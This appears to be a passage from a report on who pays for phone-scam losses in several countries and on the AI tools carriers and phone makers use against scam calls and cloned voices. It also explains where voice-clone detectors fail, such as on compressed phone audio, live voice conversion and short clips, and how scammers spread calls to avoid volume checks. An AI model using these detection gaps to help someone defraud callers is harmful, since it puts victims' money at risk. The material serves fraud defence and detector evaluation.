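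Making carriers repay every loss in full could lead them to block legitimate calls. A carrier earns only a tenth of a cent on a call, so by the same calculation it would be better off refusing any call with more than a one in 1.5 million chance of costing someone $1,500. Few calls from an unfamiliar business are that safe. The carrier would have little reason to risk connecting a hospital's call, even though that call may matter a great deal to the patient.

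One way to avoid this is to make a carrier pay only if it has failed in a specific duty. It can then protect itself by following the rules and needn't turn the hospital away, but it has no financial reason to do more than they require.

### Singapore: liability for scam texts

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024. The central bank and the telecoms regulator, IMDA, issued it as guidelines, according to *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos and Consumers for Phishing Scams*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. They give banks and mobile operators duties to prevent phishing, and set out when the regulators expect them to compensate a victim.

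The regulators call their method a "waterfall". The bank comes first because it holds the customer's money, and it should pay if it broke any of its duties. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator broke one of its own, such as the duty to filter all text messages for scams, the operator should pay. Commsrisk reported that under the 2023 proposal, the operator would then have to compensate the victim in full. If both companies met their duties, the victim gets nothing under the framework, according to IMDA.

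This scheme does not cover family-emergency calls. In *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023), IMDA described it as covering "unauthorised transactions", such as when a scammer obtains someone's login details and empties the account. A grandmother who transfers the money herself has authorised the payment. The scammer must also have posed as a legitimate organisation that serves people in Singapore, which excludes callers posing as a grandson. The operators' duties concern texts, so an operator would not be liable even if a caller used a bank manager's cloned voice to talk a customer into a transfer.

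Singapore's four mobile operators said jointly that they had already implemented their duties under the framework, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Singapore's major mobile network operators assures public of compliance*. They also said that they strictly check SIM card registrations and let customers block international calls and texts.

If the operators were right, the framework could have changed little on the day it began. The prospect of paying may have pushed them to act during the 14 months after the regulators opened their consultation, or they may have been taking most of these measures anyway. A fall in losses after December 2024 wouldn't show which explanation is correct. The number of payouts would also be a poor measure of the framework's effect, because an operator that meets its duties may never have to pay, even if those duties stop little fraud.

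### Australia: broader duties from 2027

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, carriers and digital platforms such as social media. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* lists its six principles, which concern governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting. Three of them require a company to take "reasonable steps" against scams, and a code for each industry is meant to explain what those steps involve.

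The government brought the three industries into the framework on May 28, 2026, and published draft codes the same day. Companies had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free dispute service, by September 1, but most of their duties don't begin until March 31, 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page by ASIC, the country's financial regulator. No carrier can therefore have paid compensation yet for breaking those duties.

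Gilbert + Tobin (2026), an Australian law firm, puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million for each breach and says victims will also be able to sue for damages. A victim who doesn't want to go to court can complain to the company and then to the dispute service.

Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) describes a government proposal to compensate victims automatically for losses under A$3,000. This makes sense because working out which of three companies was at fault could easily cost more than the claim. But the victims of the Boston scheme lost an average of about US$12,500 each, so a family in their position would need the slower route.

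The Australian framework seems to cover people who make the payment themselves. The draft codes would require banks to confirm the payee and give customers targeted warnings, which would do little to stop a thief who already had the customer's password. The draft also refers to any scam "relating to, connected with, or using" a regulated service, which is broad enough to include a scam carried out by phone.

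It is much less clear what a carrier would have to do about that call. The Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—SPF Codes) Instrument 2026* (2026), which contains the draft codes, has a dozen sections specifically for banks and about a dozen for digital platforms, but its contents page lists none under the telecoms heading. Carriers would share the general duties, which include training staff, keeping systems secure, providing a way to report scams, and supervising the companies that help them provide their service.

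Disputes would then be about which steps count as reasonable. A carrier that delivered a single cloned-voice call from a genuine mobile number could convincingly argue that no reasonable step would have stopped the call. The carrier would have a weaker defence if other customers had already reported the number.

The draft would require banks and platforms, but not carriers, to assess the risks before disrupting a suspected scam and to reverse the action if the activity turns out to be legitimate. A business whose calls a carrier had wrongly blocked would have to seek help outside the framework. Exempting carriers seems wrong, since they would face penalties for doing too little.

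### When the bank pays instead

Britain puts the cost on banks and other payment companies. Since October 2024, someone tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK has been able to claim back up to £85,000. The company that sent the money and the one that received it each pay half, and the carrier that delivered the scammer's call pays nothing.

This rule protects victims of voice cloning better than Singapore's does. It applies regardless of how the scammer made contact or whose voice they used, so it covers a father who transfers money after hearing what sounds like his daughter. It wouldn't help anyone who handed cash to a driver, as the Boston victims did.

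The rule gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious payments but gives carriers no new reason to stop suspicious calls. Yet British losses to scams that began with a call or text fell between 2022 and 2025. Ofcom had told carriers to block certain spoofed calls, which suggests that a clear instruction can sometimes reduce losses without making carriers liable for them.

In November 2025, European Union negotiators provisionally agreed on a narrower version, a payment services regulation that would require a bank to refund customers deceived by someone posing as that bank. It would cover scams that clone a bank employee's voice but not those that clone a grandson's.

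Thailand has gone further, at least on paper. An emergency decree that took effect in April 2025 makes banks, carriers and social media companies share responsibility for losses unless they show that they met their regulators' standards. Placing the burden of proof on the companies helps victims, who have no way of finding out what happened inside a carrier's network. The carrier has the records, so it is reasonable to ask it to produce them.

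| Place | Who may have to pay | A victim who sends money after a relative's cloned voice rings | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The bank, or the mobile operator if the bank met its duties | Outside the scheme | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | Banks, carriers and platforms that break their duties | Apparently within it | Most duties start March 31, 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Both payment companies | Within it, for UK bank transfers | In force since October 2024 |
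| European Union | The bank that the scammer imitated | Outside the scheme | Agreed provisionally in 2025, not yet in application |
| Thailand | Banks, carriers and platforms that miss their standards | Probably within it | In force since April 2025 |

### The argument over carrier liability

INCOMPAS (2026) objected to the FCC's ideas for fees and bonds partly because carriers can't recognise an unlawful call in the fraction of a second before it connects. For example, a carrier in the middle of the route doesn't know whether the person being called has agreed to the call.

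This is a good argument against charging carriers for every call that later proves illegal, but a weaker one against making them pay when they have ignored warnings. A carrier can notice that investigators keep tracing fraud to the same customer without having to judge any call in an instant.

INCOMPAS also warned that carriers would block too many calls if they were penalised for every unlawful one that got through, whatever precautions they had taken. The sum at the start of this section supports that view. Such blocking would be hard to reconcile with the old principle of common carriage, under which a phone company must serve the public without unreasonable discrimination. A carrier that dropped every small business with an overseas call centre would reduce its own risk but cut off honest customers.

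INCOMPAS says any scheme would cost small carriers with thin margins the most and leave foreign scammers unaffected. The claim about scammers is doubtful, because some buy service from an American carrier or run one themselves, as the FCC says Royal Tiger did. Making such a carrier put up money before it could send calls would put the cost on roughly the right people.

A common objection to any refund is that people who expect one will be less careful. This may be true of someone considering an investment that looks too good to be true, but it is less plausible for a grandmother who thinks her grandson is in jail. To discourage carelessness, the British rule lets payment companies deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, except where the customer was vulnerable.

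Banks also complain that a scheme that makes only them pay leaves them covering losses from calls that carriers delivered. In the United States, trade associations drew the FCC's attention to the carriers that let illegal calls through, in a joint letter published by the credit union group DCUC. They cited FCC action against a gateway carrier and against an originating carrier responsible for hundreds of millions of illegal calls.

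### American carriers rarely have to pay

American rules are clearer about protecting carriers that block lawful calls by mistake than about penalising carriers that let scam calls through. Since 2020, FCC rules have given carriers a defence for such mistakes, known as a safe harbour, if they use reasonable analytics that take caller ID signatures into account and let customers opt out. The FCC still expects carriers to make all reasonable efforts to avoid blocking calls from emergency call centres and government emergency numbers. No federal rule makes a carrier refund a victim just because it failed to block a scam call.

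Victims and state attorneys general can sue a carrier that knew it was carrying fraudulent calls. The National Consumer Law Center cites *Mey v. All Access Telecom*, in which a federal court in West Virginia treated a carrier as involved in placing fraudulent calls because it had "knowingly allowed" them onto its network. But a test based on knowledge can give carriers a reason not to check the calls they carry, and establishing what a carrier knew takes a lawsuit.

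Even if a victim wins, the carrier may have no money to pay. The National Consumer Law Center and seven other consumer and privacy groups described a service that sells a ready-made phone company for $2,000. The package includes registration in Wyoming, the regulatory filings and a one-year certificate for signing calls, and the buyer can pay in cryptocurrency. A search of the Robocall Mitigation Database for one street in Sheridan, Wyoming, returned more than fifty entries. The groups accept that a Wyoming address isn't evidence of fraud, but it can make the owner very hard to find.

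### Would a bond work better than a lawsuit?

The consumer groups want each carrier to post a bond before it can enter the database. A carrier would typically buy the bond from a surety, a company that promises to pay claims up to a fixed amount and then recovers the money from the carrier. The surety would therefore have a reason to check who owns the carrier and whether they can pay, which the FCC has struggled to do for thousands of filings.

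They propose a minimum bond of $250,000, rising to perhaps $1 million for carriers with a bad record, such as those that give false answers to traceback requests. Telemarketers, who already need bonds in more than twenty states, typically pay 1% to 10% of the bond's value. At those rates a $250,000 bond would cost $2,500 to $25,000, more than doubling the price of the ready-made phone company. An owner with poor credit would pay the most, and one who refused to give a name probably couldn't get a bond at all.

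Some evidence suggests that telemarketing bonds produce money for victims. In a case over a scheme that falsely promised lower credit card interest rates, the individual defendants agreed to pay $425,000, but the FTC returned more than $557,000 to consumers, with most of the difference coming from the companies' bonds. That is only one case, and it concerned the businesses that made the sales calls, not the carriers that delivered them.

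The bond amounts look small compared with the damage one gang can do. The consumer groups calculate that losses would exceed $250,000 once a scammer had defrauded 167 people of the median $1,500 each. At the Boston scheme's average loss, 20 victims would be enough. A bond is probably more useful for keeping anonymous companies out than for repaying their victims.

The FCC asked whether each consumer report of an unlawful robocall, perhaps made directly from the consumer's phone, could trigger a small payment from a carrier's bond. It also recognised that angry customers might file false reports to hurt their phone company. INCOMPAS argued that taking money from a bond based on consumer reports, without a hearing, would violate the carrier's constitutional right to due process.

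The consumer groups' main version avoids most of this problem because it requires an FCC fine or a court judgment before anyone can claim. A default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't respond, would be enough, so a carrier couldn't avoid liability by disappearing. This requirement makes the process fairer but slower, and a retired victim might wait years for a share of the money.

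INCOMPAS would rather the FCC used its existing power to fine carriers that knowingly or recklessly handle fraudulent foreign calls. But the FCC has collected so little from robocallers that fines are a weak alternative to a bond. With a bond, the money is set aside before the FCC has to seek it.

The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Robocall Elimination Act* (2026), in the version a committee approved in June, would have the FCC require a smaller bond, of up to $100,000, from carriers that can't show they have a legitimate business, proper oversight or the means to pay fines. The FCC would have to exempt established carriers, considering whether they hold a state licence or are listed on a stock exchange. These limits answer much of the complaint about burdening honest companies, though a new and honest carrier might still have to post a bond.

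The bill's bond provisions don't specify whether victims could claim. Like the FCC's definition of a robocall, the bill's definition of an unlawful robocall doesn't cover a human impostor who dials by hand and displays a genuine rented number.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, according to *Senate Passes Markey Amendments to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls* (2026), which Senator Markey's office published on August 4. A House subcommittee sent its own version to the full committee on September 1, the last step listed in FastDemocracy's *Foreign Robocall Elimination Act* (2025). The bill will lapse if no version becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

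The FCC could act without Congress if it has the legal authority, which the consumer groups say it does. Wiley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FCC asked about requiring letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment, as part of its plan to screen companies entering the database. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports that in November, 49 attorneys general were still urging the FCC to tighten entry to the database.

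## What AI defences do carriers and phone makers run?

Most of the AI that carriers use against scam calls doesn't analyse audio. It scores phone numbers by how they are used, then blocks or labels suspicious calls before anyone answers. In South Korea, all three mobile carriers and Samsung also offer software that analyses live conversations for signs of a scam, and two of the carriers check for synthetic voices. The companies report impressive results, but most of the figures are their own, and the best evidence of a fall in fraud comes from blocking numbers.

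### Scoring a number before the phone rings

Call analytics software uses the records that carriers already keep for billing. Suppose a number that was silent last month makes 4,000 calls in an afternoon. Few people answer, most of those who do hang up within ten seconds, and hardly anyone rings back. A school or a debt collector might show one or two of these signs, but all of them together suggest a robocaller. The software combines the signs into a score, along with any complaints about the number and, in the United States, the call's attestation. The carrier rejects calls with very high scores and lets those with fairly high scores ring with a warning such as "Scam Likely" on the screen.

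The large American carriers have bought much of this software from specialists: AT&T from Hiya, Verizon from TNS and T-Mobile from First Orion. The basic labelling runs in the network, and customers mostly don't have to switch it on. O2 in Britain also uses Hiya's software. Airtel, one of India's largest carriers, built its own and turned it on for all its customers in September 2024.

South Korea's SK Telecom added a model in 2025 to find scam numbers that nobody had reported. The company says it blocked 250 million spam and scam calls that year, 119% more than in 2024. Commsrisk called the company's totals "suspiciously round". The totals also combine nuisance calls with fraud, so they can't show how much money the blocking saved.

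KT, another South Korean carrier, has some outside evidence for its results. Its researchers built a model that identifies suspected phishing numbers on its network, and KT sends these numbers to a police response team. The police block them immediately through Circuit Breaker, a system they run with the carriers, and the owner loses the service unless they object within seven days. According to DigitalToday, a South Korean technology news site, this stopped 9,822 numbers after full operation began in January 2026. Reports to the police of phishing losses fell by 25%, from 10,496 in the six weeks before to 7,843 in the six weeks after. Reports of callers posing as institutions fell by 44%.

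These are police counts, so they don't depend on KT's definition of a scam. But Circuit Breaker had started only two months earlier, and there was no comparison group, so it would be wrong to credit KT's model with the whole fall. KT also says that about 75% of loss reports involved numbers linked to ones its model had flagged. That sounds like good coverage, but it doesn't show how many innocent people's numbers the model also flagged.

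Carriers need a steady supply of known bad numbers to keep such models current. South Korea's internet agency, KISA, collects spam reports and passes frequently reported numbers to the carriers. Shin reports in *KISA and LG Corp. Strengthen Measures Against Voice Spam* (2026) that KISA agreed in July 2026 to exchange data with LG Uplus, the third carrier. LG Uplus supplies numbers identified by ixi-O, its AI calling app, and KISA provides about 15 million records of voice spam a year. Edaily's *악성문자 5억건·스팸전화 1200만건…AI가 미리 막았다* (2026), an article on KISA's work with Samsung and LG Uplus, puts the number of spam calls blocked at 12 million.

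SK Telecom customers have been able to report spam to KISA from the company's A.Dot Phone app since September 30, 2026. They sent only about 1,300 reports in the first month, according to 최 (2026), in *SKT 에이닷 음성스팸 신고 '1300건'⋯KISA, "이통사와 협업 음성스팸 분석 성과*. KISA has struggled to analyse calls reported without a recording, so it hopes the app will bring in more detailed reports. It aims to connect KT's and LG Uplus's apps during 2027.

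Calls from ordinary mobile numbers remain a weak point. In November 2026, South Korean carriers faced criticism for failing to block scam calls from numbers starting with 010, the country's mobile prefix (Kim, 2026, *Why Can’t Telco Stop ‘010’ Voice Phishing Calls?*). A gang with a SIM box can spread its calls over many such numbers so that none has an unusually high call volume, and detection software has even less data to work with when there is only a single targeted call.

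### Answering the call with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can question an unknown caller before the phone's owner decides whether to pick up. It answers the call, asks in a synthetic voice who is calling and why, and transcribes the reply on the screen. Google has offered this on its Pixel phones since 2018, and Apple added a version to the iPhone in September 2025. Both run on the phone and are optional.

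LG Uplus's ixi-O app can also answer calls from unknown numbers. Lee (2026), writing for LG AI Research, describes how the lab adapted its EXAONE language model to run on the phone and identify a caller's purpose through conversation.

Call screening should work well against mass robocalls, since an ordinary recording can't answer a question, but a live scammer can answer with a lie. The cloned voice doesn't help the scammer at this stage, because a grandmother reads "It's Tom, I've had an accident" instead of hearing it. Even so, the message might well be enough to make her pick up.

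### Keeping the scammer talking

The same technology can waste a scammer's time. In November 2024, O2 introduced "Daisy", a chatbot with the voice of an elderly woman, and got Daisy's phone numbers onto lists that scammers use. Like a scammer's AI agent, Daisy used a language model to write its replies, which rambled about knitting or family. O2 ran the system itself, so customers had nothing to install. O2 said Daisy kept some callers on the line for up to 40 minutes.

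Daisy was partly a publicity campaign, and the length of its calls doesn't show whether scammers reached fewer real customers. A gang loses paid working time when a human caller spends 40 minutes talking to a machine, but it would lose much less if the caller were also a machine. In the ViKing experiment, each successful AI scam call cost about a dollar or less, so running a decoy might cost O2 as much as the scam call costs the gang.

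Decoys may be more useful for gathering information. Apate.ai, an Australian company, uses them to collect scammers' scripts and details of the bank accounts they want money sent to. A bank that learns of such an account early can stop real victims' payments to it.

### Listening for a scam script

Other systems leave the customer to answer the call and then monitor the conversation. GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from the mobile industry's trade association, describes how ixi-O does this on the phone:

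1. One program finds the parts of the call in which someone is speaking.
2. Speech recognition turns them into text.
3. A small language model judges whether the conversation so far is likely to be a scam.
4. If it is, the phone sounds an alert and displays a warning.

LG Uplus trained the language model on police and National Forensic Service records of real scam calls, after removing personal details. To fit the model on a phone, the company used quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

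KT's version works similarly. It converts speech to text and uses a small language model to look for statements related to financial fraud, according to Mobile World Live. KT offers it through Whowho, a spam-blocking app made by the company VP. Android users on any carrier can use it, but they must also install a separate call-recording app, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*.

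SK Telecom's A.Dot Phone has had script detection since late 2025, but users must turn it on in the settings. Samsung's alert is on by default in the Phone app of Galaxy phones with recent software, so it may reach people who would never look for such a feature. Both give two levels of warning. After a suspicious call, A.Dot Phone labels the number, so the user sees a warning if the scammer calls from it again.

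Google introduced a similar feature, Scam Detection, on Pixel phones in the United States in late 2024. It also analyses the call on the phone itself and is off until the owner turns it on. It beeps during the call to tell the other person that it is running.

Script detection can work against a cloned voice because it examines the words. A caller who pretends to be a grandson, needs bail money today and begs his grandmother not to tell anyone is following a familiar script. But honest callers may also need money urgently, and KT has acknowledged false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and payment collection.

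Some apps reduce false alarms by ignoring callers the user already knows. A.Dot Phone skips saved contacts and registered business numbers, according to Asia Business Daily's *A.Dot Adds AI Voice Phishing Detection Feature... Immediate Alerts for Suspicious Calls*, and Samsung's alert covers only unknown numbers. This is sensible for nearly every call and spares people from having software monitor their family conversations, but if a scammer managed to display a grandson's saved number, the phone would not analyse the call.

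A frightened person may ignore a warning, so the carriers have begun alerting other people too. Since April 2026, SK Telecom has let users register up to ten guardians, who get a message when the app suspects a scam. DigitalToday reports that guardians don't need the app or an SK Telecom contract. A guardian could call the bank while the suspected scam call is still going on.

KT was due to start sending its warnings directly to K-Bank in April 2025 so that the bank could stop withdrawals. SK Telecom also combines phone and bank data in a system called ScamVanguard. In a two-week test, the Industrial Bank of Korea used it to stop 26 cases of voice phishing and avoid losses of about 590 million won (roughly $400,000), according to Asia Business Daily's *Preventing 26 Cases of Voice Phishing*. The test was small and the companies reported it themselves, but a bank can at least see whether a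 customer is about to send money, which a phone app can't.

### Checking the voice itself

South Korean carriers check voices in two ways, the first of which is to compare the caller's voice with those of known criminals. KT added this feature in July 2025, using recordings of real scammers from the National Forensic Service, according to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025). The software turns the caller's voice into a voiceprint, a set of measurements much like the embeddings that cloning systems use, and looks for a match. LG Uplus has a similar feature, and SK Telecom began using voiceprints in March 2026.

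Samsung also wants to add voiceprint analysis. Korean privacy law treats voiceprints as sensitive data, so analysing them normally requires the speaker's consent, which scammers are unlikely to give. Edaily's *범인 동의 없어도 성문 분석"…AI 보이스피싱 방지 앱 나온다* (2026) reports that Samsung and the National Forensic Service applied for an exemption to test such a service.

Voice matching could be effective against a caller who phones hundreds of victims in his own voice. It should fail if he uses a cloned voice, so the carriers pair it with a voice-clone detector, which checks for signs that software produced the speech.

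LG Uplus launched its detector, Anti-DeepVoice, on June 30, 2025. The company trained it on 3,000 hours of calls, and it returns a result in five seconds, according to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. It looks for abnormal high frequencies that speech synthesis leaves behind and people can't hear, according to Asia Business Daily's *Free AI Phishing Blocker"... LG Uplus Aims for 6 Million ixi-O Users*. The phone connection may remove some of these frequencies, because a traditional line carries nothing above 4,000 hertz, although modern mobile calls carry higher frequencies.

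KT's detector came from a system that checks callers' identities at the national health insurer's customer centre. KT says the detector identifies text-to-speech. Live voice conversion, which starts with a real person talking, could be harder for it to recognise.

In November 2026 KT launched a service that also analyses the caller's speaking speed and tone (차, 2026, *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬*). This might help with live scammers, who tend to hurry and pressure their victims, but a genuine caller in trouble, such as a grandson calling from a police station, would sound agitated too.

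The table compares the services that monitor live calls.

| Service | What it checks | Who turns it on | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Phone app | Script | On by default | Samsung |
| SK Telecom A.Dot Phone | Script, known criminals' voices | User | SK Telecom |
| KT Whowho | Script, known criminals' voices, synthetic voices | User, after installing two apps | KT, in VP's app |
| LG Uplus ixi-O | Script, known criminals' voices, synthetic voices | User, by installing the app | LG Uplus |
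| Google Scam Detection | Script | User | Google |

All five were designed to analyse the conversation on the phone itself rather than in the network. South Korea's science ministry emphasised this in February 2026, when it urged people to use the four Korean services over the Lunar New Year holiday.

ixi-O detects scams and fake voices on the phone, but it sends the text of a call to a server if the user wants a summary, and the server can keep the summary for up to six months. LG Uplus explained this in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus*. By August 2026 the company had also begun collecting original call audio from users who agreed, partly to improve scam detection, as 박 reports in *[단독] LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화* (2026). Until then it had trained its AI only on customers' call transcripts, which are of little use for teaching software what a synthetic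 voice sounds like.

### What do the reported results measure?

KT has explained its estimates more fully than the others. It analysed 1,528 calls that had triggered warnings in its app in the two months after it launched script detection in January 2025. It found that 392 came from numbers on a police blacklist or from people posing as prosecutors or police. It multiplied 392 by 41 million won (nearly $30,000), the government's figure for the average loss per case, and announced that it had prevented about 16 billion won in losses. Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* sets out the calculation.

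The calculation assumes that all 392 people would have lost the average amount if the phone hadn't warned them. Most would probably have lost nothing. Even among Americans who went to the trouble of reporting an imposter scam to the FTC, about four in five had lost no money. KT may well have saved some customers from serious losses, but the estimate of 16 billion won looks far too high.

KT's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. It reported 90.3% for those first two months, although only about a quarter of the 1,528 warnings were confirmed in the way it described. KT presumably judged the rest itself. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* credits KT for admitting to false alarms but notes that it didn't publish a rate for them.

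KT put the accuracy of its voice phishing detection software at 97.2% by the last quarter of 2025. Kim (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* that KT analysed more than 46.8 million calls that year and claimed to have prevented 3,000 cases. If the software had misjudged 2.8% of those calls, it would have made about 1.3 million mistakes, or more than 400 for every case prevented. KT must therefore be using a narrower measure, perhaps the share of checked warnings that proved correct. That measure wouldn't include the scams that the app missed.

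LG Uplus makes a much larger claim. GSMA's *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, a web version of the case study, says that Anti-DeepVoice detected over 5,500 manipulated voices within a month of its launch and prevented an estimated 290 billion won (roughly $200 million) in losses. The page doesn't explain the estimate, but police figures for early 2025 put the average loss at 53 million won per case, and multiplying that by 5,500 gives about 290 billion. LG Uplus seems to have assumed that every voice it detected would otherwise have led to an average loss.

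The claimed savings can't be right. Voice phishing cost victims in South Korea 642.1 billion won in the first half of 2025, or about 107 billion a month. One feature of one carrier's app would have had to prevent almost three times that monthly loss. Some of the 5,500 calls may not have been scams, since honest companies also use synthetic voices, and some of the voices may have been human.

The two versions of the case study differ on what LG Uplus counted. The web version lists an average of 2,000 suspicious calls flagged by ixi-O each month since November 2024, in addition to the 5,500 voices. The other version gives about 5,500 detections a month and 95% accuracy for the whole system, without separating scripts from voices.

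*AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (박, 2026) reports that South Korea's privacy regulator won a presidential prize in November 2026 for helping to launch live scam detection. Such official support doesn't show whether these services work. The police could test Samsung's alert, which works only on Galaxy phones with One UI 8.0 or later, by comparing losses among people of similar ages whose phones do and don't have it. This would measure the money victims actually lost, so nobody would have to guess what would have happened after each warning.

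## What limits AI detection of scam calls and cloned voices?

The best voice-clone detectors now make very few mistakes on clean recordings, but phone audio and unfamiliar cloning software still cause many errors. Cloned voices are so rare among ordinary calls that most alarms from even a very accurate detector would be false. Privacy law and the design of phones restrict who can analyse a call. A synthetic voice also doesn't prove that the caller is a scammer.

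### How developers train and score a detector

Developers train a detector on large collections of recordings labelled real or fake. The detector scores each clip by how likely the voice is to be synthetic. Training adjusts the detector until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, so nobody has to specify what a fake sounds like.

Detection software may learn something irrelevant. If the fakes in a collection happen to have shorter silences than the real clips, for example, it can do well just by measuring silences. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues say in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) that detectors had nearly solved most research datasets through shortcuts of this kind. The Microsoft researchers removed the silences from their own data.

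To turn scores into verdicts, the developer chooses a threshold and treats every clip above it as fake. Two error rates then describe the results:

false positive rate = real clips flagged as fake / all real clips

miss rate = fake clips accepted as real / all fake clips

A detector with a higher threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more fakes. Researchers often summarise a detector by its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate. Guessing gives an EER of 50%.

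A system with a low EER can still perform poorly at the threshold a bank or carrier would use. On most of ASVspoof 5, a large public test, Delgado's leading system had an EER of 3.8%. When the researchers set the threshold so that only 1% of real clips caused a false alarm, the system missed 33.8% of the fakes.

### Do detectors recognise new cloning software?

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how that test was made harder than earlier editions, with many more speakers and recording conditions, fakes from outside contributors and, for the first time, fakes designed to defeat detectors. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 12 open-source and three commercial detectors on 14 datasets. Seven of the open-source detectors had an equal error rate (EER) below 1% on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, but most of them had been trained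 on that edition's data. On ASVspoof 5, the same seven had EERs between 14% and 36%.

Commercial products have since improved a great deal. The French company Whispeak had an EER of 9.9% on ASVspoof 5 in the 2025 paper. By November 2026, the arena's online leaderboard listed a newer Whispeak version at 0.71% and three rivals between 0.38% and 0.79%, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a competing product. The 2026 paper notes that the arena hasn't documented which part of the test it used.

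Some of this progress may come from training detectors on recordings similar to those in the test. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that training a detector on ASVspoof 5's own training recordings halved its equal error rate (EER) on the test recordings, but a scammer's calls won't come with a matching training set.

Fakes from the internet are a tougher test for detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages, mostly clips that journalists and social media users had flagged as suspicious during 2024. It measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip. Three open-source detectors with AUCs of 0.99 or more on an older test fell to between 0.43 and 0.58 on these clips, where guessing would give 0.5.

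The best commercial detector judged 89% of the clips correctly and caught 84% of the fakes. Those figures may be slightly high because the labelling favoured the products under test. When the researchers couldn't trace a suspicious clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight freely available detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. The best had an equal error rate (EER) of 29%, and most did only slightly better than guessing, or did worse. On speech from one voice-conversion system, no detector had an EER below 41%. This is worrying because scammers could use voice conversion during live calls.

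The study is less helpful on how noise and compression affect detection. Adding white noise seemed to make the best detector more accurate, but Sharma and Wang altered only the fake clips, so the detector may just have been reacting to the noise.

The most encouraging results come from Podonos, a speech-evaluation company that keeps its test's answers secret. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report that 13 of the 28 systems on Podonos' October list reached at least 95% accuracy, up from two of eight in May. The top two, both from the researchers' company, made three errors each in 4,524 clips. Most free detectors did about as well as guessing. According to Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, one flagged every clip as fake and scored 50% because half were fake.

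There are also reasons for some caution about these results. Most vendors ran the test on their own computers and sent in their answers. The real speech came from three well-known public collections, which developers may already have used for training. Most importantly, the clips were clean English recordings that had never passed through a phone network.

Scammers can also change their methods when calls stop working, while a detector's developer may not learn about the change until victims report losses. Publishing test data helps outsiders check vendors' claims but can also help people evade detection, which is why Chandra and colleagues restrict access to their collection. A high score in October is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work the following spring, unless its developer keeps retraining it and someone independent keeps testing it.

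### What a phone call does to the evidence

A phone call removes or blurs many of the traces that cloning software leaves in the sound. The network cuts off the higher frequencies and compresses the sound to save capacity, and internet calls lose some packets of data. The phone may also suppress background noise, which changes the voice as well.

*SONAR* (2025) shows that one detector relied heavily on high frequencies. Its equal error rate (EER) rose from about 6% to about 50% as the audio's sampling rate fell from 16,000 to 4,000 measurements per second. A traditional phone line uses 8,000, so it would remove some but not all of this evidence.

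Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, sent real and fake speech through seven calling and meeting apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on the original recordings had an equal error rate of 5.4% before transmission and 13.8% afterwards. Training it on recordings that had been through the apps cut the error rate after transmission to 8.4%, and training it on matched pairs of clips from before and after transmission cut it to 6.8%. Much of the lost accuracy is therefore due to the training data, which developers can fix by collecting enough realistic calls.

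Delgado and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ordinary phone calls. They had 80 people role-play genuine and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre, using ten speech generators and at least 16 types of phone. At a 1% false alarm rate, their leading system caught 88.2% of the fakes in one set of call conditions and 76.3% in another. Adding recordings of phone calls to the training data helped more on these calls than adding a much larger amount of artificially processed speech.

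This is probably the most relevant test for phone fraud, although it is small. It included 1,143 segments of genuine speech, so a 1% false positive rate means that about 11 were wrongly flagged as fake. The participants were also acting, and a real grandson in a police station might sound quite different from someone pretending to ask about a bank transfer.

**Short clips.** A cloned voice may be on the line for only a few seconds before a human "lawyer" takes over. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on short clips with different levels of compression and packet loss. One standard detector had an average equal error rate (EER) of 0.99% on two-second clips and 5.88% on half-second clips. The researchers' own detector had rates of 0.36% and 3.44%. Clip length affected accuracy more than connection quality did, perhaps because the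 researchers had trained every detector on speech with similar damage.

Dowerah and colleagues found that adding room echo raised the equal error rate (EER) of three leading open-source detectors by about half. In Chandra's collection, background noise reduced accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, even after the researchers retrained the detectors on similar clips. Non-English speech reduced it by about seven points.

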